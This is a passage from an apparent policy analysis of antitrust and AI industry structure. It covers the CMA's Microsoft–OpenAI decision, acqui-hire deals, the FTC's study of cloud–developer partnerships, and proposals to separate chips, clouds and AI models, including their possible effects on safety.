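The CMA then looked at three possible sources of control, beginning with **investment**. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but could not appoint a director, and its voting rights mostly covered the usual protections for investors. The CMA still found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. But OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors that included Microsoft and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks.

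Microsoft's **supply of computing power** gave it a stronger hold over OpenAI, which had to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, while its need for computing power grew rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft could use this to put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft loosened the terms to let OpenAI obtain more capacity from other suppliers, mainly for research and training. This made possible Stargate, a data centre venture with a planned initial investment of $100 billion. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity and remained the only supplier for OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build products on its models.

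Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later agreed to put ChatGPT features on Apple's devices, apparently without resistance from Microsoft. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI had launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers.

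The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had found other investors, suppliers and partners, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. The published decision omits many examples to protect commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge how close the case was. The CMA also stressed that it had found only that it had no power to review the partnership, not that the partnership was harmless.

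The CMA gave particular weight to the January changes, which worked partly like a remedy because they gave OpenAI a choice of suppliers. But the CMA had not ordered them and could not have stopped the companies from reversing them. OpenAI's growing demand for computing power may explain the changes just as well as the investigation does.

### The partnership since the decision

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent, counting shares that other investors could still claim, and gave up its right of first refusal on computing capacity. The two companies amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The current terms in the table come from Microsoft's announcements and OpenAI's *NEXT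 PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*.

| Term | 2023 agreements | At the CMA's decision, March 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | A capped share of profits | A capped share of profits, plus its part of the 2024 funding | Shares, about 27% when OpenAI reorganised |
| Who may supply computing power | Microsoft only | Others, within limits | Any cloud company, though products normally launch first on Azure |
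| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | In both directions | In both directions | From OpenAI to Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap |

Vaithyanathan argues that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft never ended but was converted into a shareholding and a new set of contractual rights. This is a fair description of the ownership, but OpenAI is now much freer to choose suppliers and customers than it was in 2023. It would be harder to argue today that Microsoft determines OpenAI's policy, even though Microsoft's ownership is easier to see.

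Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, about 11 per cent of its revenue, in the quarter that ended in September 2026. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of how much of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. As OpenAI's supplier, Microsoft therefore has to be careful about threatening to cut it off. Microsoft also competes with OpenAI, because it now builds its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

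### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large company can get a smaller developer's technology without buying the developer, by hiring its founders and best researchers and paying for a licence to its models. The developer's shareholders still own it, but the people who would have built its next model now work for the larger company.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired much of the team at Inflection, the developer of the Pi chatbot, and Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft AI. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June. Google followed in August with Character.AI, whose former chief executive became one of three people leading work on Gemini.

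Regulators have not treated these deals consistently, as Vaithyanathan's survey shows.

| Deal | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Britain, Germany | Outside merger control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Britain | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft and Mistral | Britain, Brazil | Outside merger control |
| Google and Character.AI | Brazil | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Britain | Counted as a merger, then cleared |
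| Microsoft and Inflection | European Union | Procedure closed |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Brazil | Review ordered |

The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer, for two weeks. It formally opened the case on 16 May 2024 and closed it the next day, according to its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). By contrast, the CMA could treat the Inflection deal as the acquisition of a business because Microsoft had taken over the team and some of the assets, even though it had not bought the company.

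In Brazil, the Inflection deal fell below the revenue thresholds for mandatory notification, but Article 88(7) of the country's competition law lets the authority review smaller deals at its discretion. The authority used that power because it thought the deal had the same economic substance as an ordinary acquisition. This is a sensible way to treat a developer whose value lies in its researchers, since such a company can have very little revenue and still be an important future competitor.

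Even if the authority finds harm, it will struggle to find a good remedy. Microsoft could give up a licence, but nobody can order researchers to return to Inflection, and their old team may no longer exist. A structural remedy for such a deal would have to come before the staff move, but the companies have little reason to notify anyone if they believe the deal is not a merger.

### What the FTC learned about the partnerships

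The United States has studied these arrangements without challenging them. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers returns to them as spending on their cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, not counting any commitment attached to the last $4 billion of investment. Google had invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the investor's cloud, and the service costs $2.5 billion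 to provide. The investor has then paid a net $2.5 billion for its shares, less than any outside investor would have to pay. One cloud company also noted that it could use the data centres itself or rent them to others if its partner ran out of money.

The investors also received rights that an ordinary shareholder would not expect. At least one partnership required the developer to launch new models on the investor's cloud no later than on its own service. Several partnerships gave the investor access to models, training methods or source code. One investor saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another investor wrote that the partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure.

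Developers also benefited from discounted computing power, engineering support and access to the cloud companies' business customers. But switching cloud providers can be slow. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and its public code suggests that it was still moving 17 months later. Switching is also harder for a developer that has adapted its software to Amazon's own chips, because only Amazon's cloud offers them.

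FTC staff also discussed the partnerships' possible effects, including cloud companies denying chips to their partners' rivals. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the agency's chairman, voted to publish the report but objected to that part. He argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, drew a firmer conclusion in the FTC press release, saying that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

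Ferguson was right about the limits of the evidence. The study documents contract terms and flows of information, and staff wrote that the effect on competition was beyond its scope. It includes one cloud company's admission in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods, but a general shortage would explain this without any favouritism towards a partner.

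### Whether partial stakes add up

Vaithyanathan mainly argues that merger control examines one deal at a time, while the power of a few suppliers grows across many deals. If the same three or four companies provide the money and computing power for most frontier developers, the industry may become concentrated even if none of them controls a developer.

Partial ownership can change a supplier's incentives long before it gives control. Suppose a cloud company owns 27 per cent of a developer and considers refusing chips to that developer's rival. The refusal would cost the cloud company $100 million a year in profit. To make up the loss through its shareholding alone, its partner's profit would have to rise by

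$100 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ $370 million.

If the cloud company owns 5 per cent of its partner, the partner would have to gain $2 billion to offset the cloud company's loss from refusing a customer. With full ownership, a gain of $100 million would be enough. A small stake therefore seems fairly harmless unless chips are scarce. During a shortage, the cloud company can rent the same chips to another customer at once, so the refusal costs it almost nothing and even a 5 per cent stake could affect the decision.

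Stakes in several competitors create another problem. If an investor owns 20 per cent of each of two developers and one takes $100 million of profit from the other, the investor's $20 million gain and $20 million loss cancel out. It would therefore prefer that the developers not spend money competing for each other's customers. Amazon may have a milder version of this interest. It owns part of Anthropic and has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 per cent, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon's ability to act on such an interest depends on its influence over each company, and no public evidence shows that it has tried.

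The usual objection to a wider test is that it would catch ordinary investment. A venture capital fund may own 15 per cent of dozens of start-ups and advise all of them, and a bank may have the right to veto a borrower's new debts. If each such relationship needed approval, small companies would wait longer for money and spend more on lawyers. The harm could be especially great in AI. The FTC found that cloud companies were by far the largest sources of funding and computing power for OpenAI and Anthropic, so blocking their investments might have left fewer independent developers.

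A narrower rule could avoid much of this by requiring approval only when the investor competes with the developer or supplies something the developer cannot easily replace. A pension fund would be exempt, while Microsoft's investment in OpenAI would need approval on both grounds. Regulators would still have to decide which investments were harmful, but they would have far fewer to examine.

In the OpenAI case, the deadline had passed by the time the partnership looked important. A wider test would not have fixed this, because British law already covered material influence.

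Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Kevin Frazier suggest that an agency could get around this by approving an acquisition on condition that the buyer sells it later if the market becomes too concentrated, for instance if a few firms hold most of the computing power. They also suggest making dominant AI firms prove that their acquisitions are harmless. They offer both ideas for discussion and do not fully endorse either.

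Skrmetti and Frazier worry mainly about "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a potential rival before it can grow. They cite a drug industry study that found companies were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue developing a drug they had acquired if it overlapped with one of their own. This evidence is hard to apply to partial stakes, because Microsoft's money helped OpenAI grow. But a conditional sale might suit partial stakes better than complete mergers. Microsoft could sell shares in OpenAI without dividing any staff or computer systems, whereas a company that has absorbed a competitor would have to split up its own operations. The sale would, however, leave the supply contracts and the licence in place, and these mattered at least as much as the investment in the CMA's decision.

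Critics object that stricter merger rules could reduce investment in start-ups, because founders and investors often count on selling to a larger company. Skrmetti and Frazier answer that venture capital thrives in biotechnology despite more active merger review. Their argument is weaker for frontier developers, which need far more money and have fewer possible funders.

### If investment dries up

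In a downturn, partial stakes could become full ownership. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the danger to the railroad busts and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

A developer that has promised billions of dollars to a cloud company still owes the money if its revenue falls or investors withdraw. The cloud company may then be the only bidder with enough cash and detailed knowledge of the business. It could forgive the debt in exchange for shares or buy the developer outright. Documents in the FTC study show that some of the companies already regarded a full acquisition as possible, although others were less receptive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that his company had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

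A complete takeover would clearly count as a merger, so an agency could review it. But blocking the sale might cause the developer to close and its researchers to scatter, and merger law generally allows a rescue if a company would otherwise fail and no less harmful buyer exists. The cloud company could also avoid a takeover by hiring the staff and extending its licence. An agency would have more options if, before the crisis, it had looked for other buyers or limited the cloud company's claims on the developer.

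The concern is still a prediction, and the suppliers might be too weak to benefit if it came true. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a customer worth $10 billion a quarter. A cloud company that had borrowed heavily to build data centres might have to sell assets itself.

### What these ties could mean for safety

The CMA and the FTC were studying competition, and neither asked whether the partnerships made AI more dangerous. Some of the relationships they documented could still affect safety.

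The CMA's evidence shows that Microsoft could use computing supply to influence OpenAI's commercial decisions. Whether a supplier would use the same leverage over safety is conjecture, and doing so could either weaken or strengthen safety. A cloud company that wanted quicker returns might press for an early release, while one worried about its reputation might refuse to run a model it considered unsafe. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. It later gave the CMA examples of Microsoft's leverage, but the published decision contains none that concern safety.

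The evidence about corporate governance is better. In November 2023 OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but Microsoft's job offers strengthened the staff's threat to leave, which made using that power very damaging. A future board that wanted to stop a dangerous project could face the same threat. The CMA did not examine whether Altman's return made OpenAI less careful.

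Investors' access to developers' methods is also well documented, but its effect on safety is uncertain. A company that learns how far a competitor has advanced may hurry its own work, or it may learn a useful safety technique. The security risk is clearer, because each additional company with a copy of a model gives thieves another place to steal it from.

The licence could also weaken rules that apply to the company that trains a model. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, and the announced terms do not settle whether it could internally use a model that OpenAI had judged too dangerous to release. A conduct rule could address this by extending the developer's safety duties to anyone who receives a copy of the model, without requiring Microsoft to sell its shares.

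## Proposals to separate chips, clouds and AI models

Merger control and monopoly cases start from something a particular company has done. Some scholars and advocacy groups would rather set ownership rules for the whole AI industry in advance, so that officials would not have to prove that an investment was a merger or that a monopolist broke the law. The most detailed proposal is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman. They call their approach "antimonopoly" because it goes beyond antitrust law and borrows from the rules that American governments have long applied to railways, telephones and other utilities.

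### How concentrated each layer is

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into hardware, cloud computing, models and applications. Hardware is the most concentrated. The machines that print the most advanced chips cost up to $200 million each, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes them. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 58.5 per cent of contract chip manufacturing in 2022, compared with 15.8 per cent for second-placed Samsung. Estimates of Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors ranged from 80 to 95 per cent.

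Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt policy paper. New competitors need enormous sums to build data centres. Customers find it hard to leave because they may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and pay a fee to take their data out. Some businesses have said that even a 20 per cent discount would not persuade them to switch.

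The evidence is weaker for models. Narechania and Sitaraman expected only one or a few models to survive in many fields, because training is expensive and a popular model collects data that can improve the next version. In a later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman described the model layer as more competitive than chips or clouds, with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic in the lead. Applications are even more competitive, but most run on another company's model and cloud.

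The main worry is that a company can use its power in one layer to win control of another. In 2019 Amazon launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product, in competition with the company that had developed it. In 2023 Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search engines that licensed its search data if they used the data to train their own AI. A cloud company that owns an AI developer could give that developer scarce chips first, or charge the developer's rivals more.

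American antitrust law offers little protection against this. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a margin squeeze claim against AT&T, which sold internet connections to rival providers at high wholesale prices while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court reasoned that AT&T had no duty to deal with those rivals at wholesale, so it had no duty to offer them good terms. A company that accuses a competitor of predatory pricing must also show that the competitor could later recover its losses from selling below cost. These rules are the best argument for a new statute, because under them a court may find the conduct that worries Narechania and Sitaraman lawful.

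### The tools from utility law

One proposal models structural separation on the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. A railway that owned a coal mine had a reason to give its own coal the best service, and the Act was meant to remove that reason. The proposal also includes several other tools, most of which would not change ownership.

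| Tool | Example in AI | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | A cloud company may not own a model developer | Structural |
| Non-discrimination and equal access | A cloud company must serve all customers on the same published terms | Conduct |
| Rate regulation | An agency caps the price of computing power | Conduct |
| Interoperability | Cloud companies must make it easier to move a model to a competitor | Conduct |
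| Licensing of users | Only people with suitable training may use certain services | Conduct |
| Public option | The government runs its own supercomputer and offers computing power to researchers and companies | Adds a supplier without changing existing ones |
| Industrial policy | The government subsidises new chip factories | May add suppliers |
| Cooperative ownership | Customers own the company that serves them | Structural |

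Narechania and Sitaraman mention licensing only once, as a way to keep dangerous users away from powerful services, and do not develop a licence for the companies that train models.

They warn that a public option could fail if the government simply bought computing time for researchers from Amazon or Microsoft. That would help the researchers but also give the dominant suppliers more business. They prefer publicly run machines, such as a supercomputer that Japan was building for AI companies.

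A cloud company separated from AI development has no developer of its own to favour, but it could still overcharge everybody or refuse small customers. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore see separation and non-discrimination rules as complements, but consider non-discrimination alone second best because it is harder to enforce.

### Which combinations the proposals would forbid

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it, both models and applications. They leave open whether one company should be allowed to own both chips and clouds, since the two may work better when the same engineers design them.

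The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, goes further in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. Each row below is an individual option from its list of forms that separation might take. The examples apply its wording to current companies.

| Combination AI Now would forbid | Example |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing and foundation models | Google Cloud and Gemini |
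| Cloud computing and the rest of a large technology company | Amazon's cloud and its online shop |
| Foundation models and other AI markets | OpenAI's models and ChatGPT, if an application counts as another market |
| Chip design and investment in AI developers | Nvidia's shares in Anthropic |
| A large technology company and energy companies or data centres | Meta and its data centres |
| Private equity and energy utilities or power companies | A fund that buys an electricity supplier |

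The effect on a company depends heavily on where a rule draws the boundary, as the third row shows. OpenAI would comply with a rule against combining clouds with models, but a strict rule against combining models with applications could force it to give up ChatGPT.

The Open Markets Institute, another advocacy group, recommends "structural separation and vertical integration restrictions" across the AI supply chain, without naming specific layers. It also recommends breaking up existing exclusive agreements, so its proposals would apply to contracts as well as shareholdings. The institute's report *Engineering the Cloud Commons* focuses on cloud computing and proposes regulating it as a utility, like electricity. This regulation would consist largely of conduct rules, although the institute's newsletter says the report also calls for structural separation.

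### One rule applied to the present industry

AI Now and the two professors would both bar companies that rent computing power to others from owning a frontier developer. If Congress adopted this rule, a narrow version would forbid these companies from controlling a developer, and a broad version would forbid them from holding any shares in one.

The difference is large because cloud companies hold big stakes without control. Anthropic's filing put Amazon's stake at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent after the company's stock market listing in November 2026, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). These shares generally carry no votes, and a company called Founder LLC was to hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Microsoft, which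 already has a large stake in OpenAI, also agreed to buy some non-voting Anthropic shares.

SpaceX joined the list of integrated companies in early 2026, when it merged with the developer xAI. It also rents computing power to xAI's competitor Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for the price of $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, until May 2029.

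| Company | What it must do if the rule forbids control | What else it must sell if the rule forbids any shareholding and it keeps its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Give up either Google Cloud or the business that develops Gemini | Its Anthropic shares |
| Microsoft | Give up either Azure or its own frontier models | Its OpenAI and Anthropic shares |
| Amazon | Give up either its cloud or its own model business, if its models count as frontier models | Its Anthropic and OpenAI shares |
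| SpaceX | Stop renting computing power to outsiders, or give up xAI | Nothing more on this evidence |
| Meta | Nothing, as long as it uses its data centres only for itself | Nothing, on the same condition |

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their businesses whole under either version as long as they did not start renting out data centres, though under the broad version they would get new shareholders. A foreign developer without a cloud business, such as China's DeepSeek, would be unaffected.

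SpaceX's cheapest way to comply with the rule might be to keep xAI and stop supplying Anthropic. The rule would then take computing power away from one of the independent developers it is meant to protect. Google has a similar choice in principle, but it would lose far more cloud customers. Congress could prevent such cutoffs by requiring companies to sell their AI developers and keep their clouds open to outside customers, but that would make the rule harsher.

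Google would find the separation difficult whichever business it gave up. Gemini is built into Gmail, Docs and other products, so if Google gave up Gemini, it would have to license it back or find a replacement. If Google gave up its cloud instead, somebody would have to divide data centres, chips and engineers between the new company and Google's remaining services. Judge Mehta worried about this kind of entanglement when he refused to order the sale of Chrome. Google could avoid having to find a buyer by giving its shareholders stock in a new company, but at first the same people would own both companies.

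Selling minority stakes is simpler, although Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic were worth more than $300 billion at the listing price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Their shares become ordinary voting shares when sold, so a forced sale would create many new votes. Unless Anthropic's rules protect the founders' majority, this could move control of the company towards investors who bought on the stock market, and those investors might not be more patient about safety than the founders.

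The sale would also leave Anthropic's contracts in place, so Amazon could sell every share and still be a major supplier and sales channel for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and that cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

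### Would separation make AI safer?

Narechania and Sitaraman write mainly about competition, but several of their arguments imply safety benefits. One is that cloud companies can act as checkpoints, because almost everyone who trains or runs a large model needs their services. They suggest that making cloud or model companies liable for harmful uses could lead those companies to screen their customers. A cloud company might also refuse to serve a developer it considered reckless.

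Separation would reduce, but not remove, a cloud company's financial incentive to keep supplying a reckless developer. Suppose a developer makes $4 billion of profit a year and pays $10 billion a year for computing, on which the cloud company earns a 30 per cent margin. If the cloud company owns the developer, cutting it off costs $7 billion a year in lost profit. If the two are independent, the cloud company loses only its $3 billion margin, or less if it can rent the chips to someone else.

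However, an owner can oversee AI development more closely than a supplier can. Google can find out what its developers are building, order more tests or delay a release. An independent cloud company may see little more than how much computing power its customer uses, so it may not know when to threaten to end the contract.

The other utility-style tools would also weaken the checkpoint. A strict non-discrimination rule would require the cloud company to serve a developer it wanted to refuse, and interoperability would help that developer move to a competitor. The rule would need a safety exception, and a government body would have to decide when it applied so that a cloud company couldn't use safety as an excuse to cut off a developer it disliked. But once officials decide which developers may buy computing power, they can give the same order to an integrated company, so separation would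 mainly affect whether the company obeyed willingly.

Conflicts of interest are a better argument for separation. If regulators asked cloud companies to report suspicious training runs, Google would have a reason to be lenient with Gemini and strict with Gemini's competitors. It might also learn what those competitors were working on from how they used its cloud. An independent cloud company would have less reason to do either. A firewall and an outside inspector could reduce this conflict without a sale, though firewalls have a poor record in merger cases.

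Separation would do less about the developer's own conflict between safety and profit. A separate Gemini company would still earn more by releasing a model sooner. It would also lose funding from Google's search profits, which can pay for research that earns nothing for years, and new investors might want faster returns. But a developer with no other business would suffer more from a scandal that destroyed trust in its models. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

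Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about resilience. If many hospitals, banks and government offices depend on one cloud company, an attack or a simple mistake there could stop them all. The danger is real, but separating clouds from models would leave the same three companies with most of the cloud market. Interoperability would protect a hospital better, because the hospital could restart its systems elsewhere. An additional supplier would also protect it better.

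Separating Gemini's developer from Google's data centres could create a security problem. Google now keeps Gemini's weights on its own computers. A separate developer would have to either build data centres or put the weights on another company's machines, which would give thieves another target. A good contract can reduce this risk, which Anthropic and OpenAI already accept.

Finally, more competition might improve the models themselves. A company that dominates cancer diagnosis software has little reason to correct its errors, but hospitals with a choice can switch to a more accurate product. Narechania and Sitaraman make this argument about bias and privacy, and say only that competition may help. Competition works best on faults that customers notice and want to avoid. A company that buys a model to write software may not care whether the model could help someone else make a weapon, so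 competition for its business would do little to reduce that risk.

### When integration helps and when it harms

Defenders of integration point out that hardware and software often work better when one company designs both. Google designs chips for the calculations its own models need, and Nvidia runs supercomputers partly because talented engineers want to work on them. Narechania and Sitaraman take this argument seriously enough that they would leave chips and clouds together for now, but they note that a company that profits from integration will make the technical argument whether or not it is true. A regulator with its own engineers would be better able to judge whether the argument is sound.

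*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) presents an economic model that helps distinguish the benefits from the drawbacks. In it, an application company adapts a developer's AI model for its users and pays a fee for each use. After the first period, a rival developer appears and the application company can switch.

If the developer and the application company merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged firm keeps all the revenue from each additional use, so it has more reason to improve the application. Xu and colleagues calculate its effort in the first period as

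(1 + η) × θ ÷ 2c,

where η measures how open the model is to adaptation, θ is revenue per unit of use and c reflects the cost of adaptation. In one of their numerical examples, η is 1.5, θ is 5 and c is 1, which gives an effort of 6.25. A separate application company that paid a fee of 2.5 would keep only half the revenue from each use, so with the same openness its effort would be about 3.1.

The merged firm also learns from this work, which makes the same model cheaper to adapt later. Its effort in the second period is

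(1 + η) × (1 + k × first-period effort) × θ ÷ 2c,

where k measures how much the earlier experience helps. With k at zero, second-period effort stays at 6.25. With k at 0.1, it rises to about 10.2.

In the main version of the analysis, the merged firm must keep using its own model, while a separate application company could switch to the new rival's model if it were cheaper to adapt. When experience counts for little (low k), losing that choice can outweigh the gain from removing the fee, and the merger can then reduce the firms' joint profit, the benefit to consumers and total welfare. When k is high enough, the merger increases all three. The threshold is different for each, so for some values of k the merger can benefit the firms but hurt consumers, or the reverse.

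Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the merged firm can use the rival's model for part of its business. This is better than tying the firm completely to its own model, so an access rule could preserve some of the benefits of integration at a lower cost than a breakup. But if the firm's experience with its own model is strong enough, it may still drop the rival entirely, and total welfare can fall at that point because the firm ignores the losses to consumers and to the rival.

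The model applies most directly to AI Now's suggestion to keep developers out of other AI markets. Such a ban would do the most economic damage where experience with one AI model is valuable and hard to transfer. The model includes no cloud company, so applying its result to clouds takes an extra step. The nearest equivalent of k might be how much engineers gain from working with one company's chips. If so, the specialised knowledge that makes integration efficient also makes it hard for rivals to win customers away, and the cases for integration and for intervention would be strongest in the same market. The model also leaves out accidents and political power, so it cannot show whether separation is worthwhile for safety.

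### Evidence of entry and rivalry

Critics of early intervention say the predicted takeover by large technology companies has not happened. Truth on the Market's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* points out that OpenAI leads in consumer AI and Anthropic appears to have an edge with businesses, ahead of companies with far more money and existing customers. It also cites legal scholar Jonathan Barnett, who warned in 2024 that regulators might suppress harmless or useful arrangements before they understood them.

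Supporters of separation reply that the challengers depend on the same few suppliers. Narechania and Sitaraman make the same point about open-source models. Anyone can download one, but running it for millions of people still takes rented chips, and the cloud company renting them out can promote its own model to the same customers. Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that waiting is risky because an industry gains political power as it grows. Officials know too little to regulate well early on, and later they may know enough but be unable to overcome the industry's opposition.

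Critics of separation are more convincing about models than about clouds. Developers clearly compete with one another, and even Sitaraman accepts that the model layer is more competitive. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows that a new cloud supplier can win an enormous customer, but only a company with vast resources could have won it. Anthropic can also use competing offers from Amazon, Google and SpaceX to negotiate better terms, which a small start-up cannot do. The evidence therefore supports protecting small customers more than it supports a general breakup.

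### Foreign competition

Another objection is that America needs large, integrated companies to stay ahead of China. Sitaraman answers that long-term innovation comes from competition, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models matched or beat leading American ones in early 2025 with a fraction of the resources. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly warns that protecting today's leaders could put the United States at a long-term disadvantage.

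DeepSeek only partly supports Sitaraman's argument, however. It shows that a developer can succeed without being a giant, but it also suggests that the giants have not closed the market. Some Chinese companies are also integrated. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and sells access to them through its own cloud, and an American law could not separate those businesses in China. Separating Google's businesses would therefore give Alibaba an advantage if integration speeds up development, but would benefit the United States if integration mostly protects incumbents. Which effect is larger depends on the same technical question that Narechania and Sitaraman leave open for chips and clouds.

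### Drawing the lines

Narechania and Sitaraman consider separation easy to administer, because officials only have to check whether a company is in a forbidden business. That is true once everyone agrees on the boundaries between businesses, which are hard to draw for AI companies. When OpenAI lets a customer use a model through a programming interface, it also supplies the computing power that runs the model. A broad definition of "cloud provider" would cover OpenAI, and a narrow one might let Google avoid the rule by selling computing power only in a package with software.

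Companies also expand into other layers. Nvidia designs chips but has also rented out computing on servers inside other companies' clouds. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all designed their own chips, partly to depend less on Nvidia. A rule that fixed the boundaries between layers could stop the companies most able to challenge Nvidia from doing so.

Financial ties are just as hard to classify. Amazon holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent. A limit that counted only existing shares would miss these notes. The railway rule had a similar weakness. In 1909 the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal-mining company did not by itself bar a railway from carrying that company's coal. Later decisions dealt with some of the more obvious evasions, but a simple prohibition can still lead to years of litigation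 about what it prohibits.

A statute could make separation more workable by covering only companies above a certain cloud revenue, counting convertible notes as shares and letting an agency update the definitions. But each addition would give companies something to dispute and remove some of the simplicity that makes the rule attractive.

### The case for regulating behaviour

If the lines between layers keep moving, officials might do better to regulate how companies use their power than to separate the layers. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws this lesson from the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened American telephone and cable markets to competition. It proposes that owners of computing power, models and sales channels give others access on fair and non-discriminatory terms, with oversight by an expert agency and exceptions for safety and national security.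 It also says integration can improve safety as well as efficiency. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors and says their money does not influence its findings.

Brookings calls equal access "structural prevention", but it is a conduct rule, because the companies would keep all their assets. *AI Neutrality* (2026), another Vanderbilt paper, proposes a similar duty for companies that supply models to outside application developers. It compares the duty to net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat all websites alike. Under this rule, OpenAI could keep ChatGPT but could not give it an unfair advantage over other applications that use OpenAI's models.

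Brookings acknowledges that the telecommunications industry eventually consolidated, as AT&T largely reassembled itself and local cable companies merged into a few national ones. This makes the example less encouraging. It could support continued supervision, or it could suggest that access rules fail unless the law also limits mergers.

Brookings also argues that open access has to come first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This confuses access for inspectors with access for competitors. Safety inspections do not have to wait for a more competitive market, because a developer can let an inspector examine a model in confidence without opening it to competitors. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work this way.

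Narechania and Sitaraman reply that such rules are hard to enforce, partly because customers may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on, as venues were with Live Nation. A ban on owning developers removes one large reason for a cloud company to discriminate, which leaves less discrimination for the agency to detect.

If cloud companies were separated from AI developers, the agency would no longer have to check whether a cloud company favours its own developer. It would still have to enforce the non-discrimination rules that the two professors want for independent cloud companies. Congress would have to decide whether reducing the agency's work and removing the cloud companies' conflict of interest justified dividing companies as integrated as Google.

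## The conditions on OpenAI's change of ownership

Congress has set no ownership rules for AI developers, but in 2025 two state attorneys general negotiated some for OpenAI. They could do so because a charity controlled the company.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In 2024 it planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

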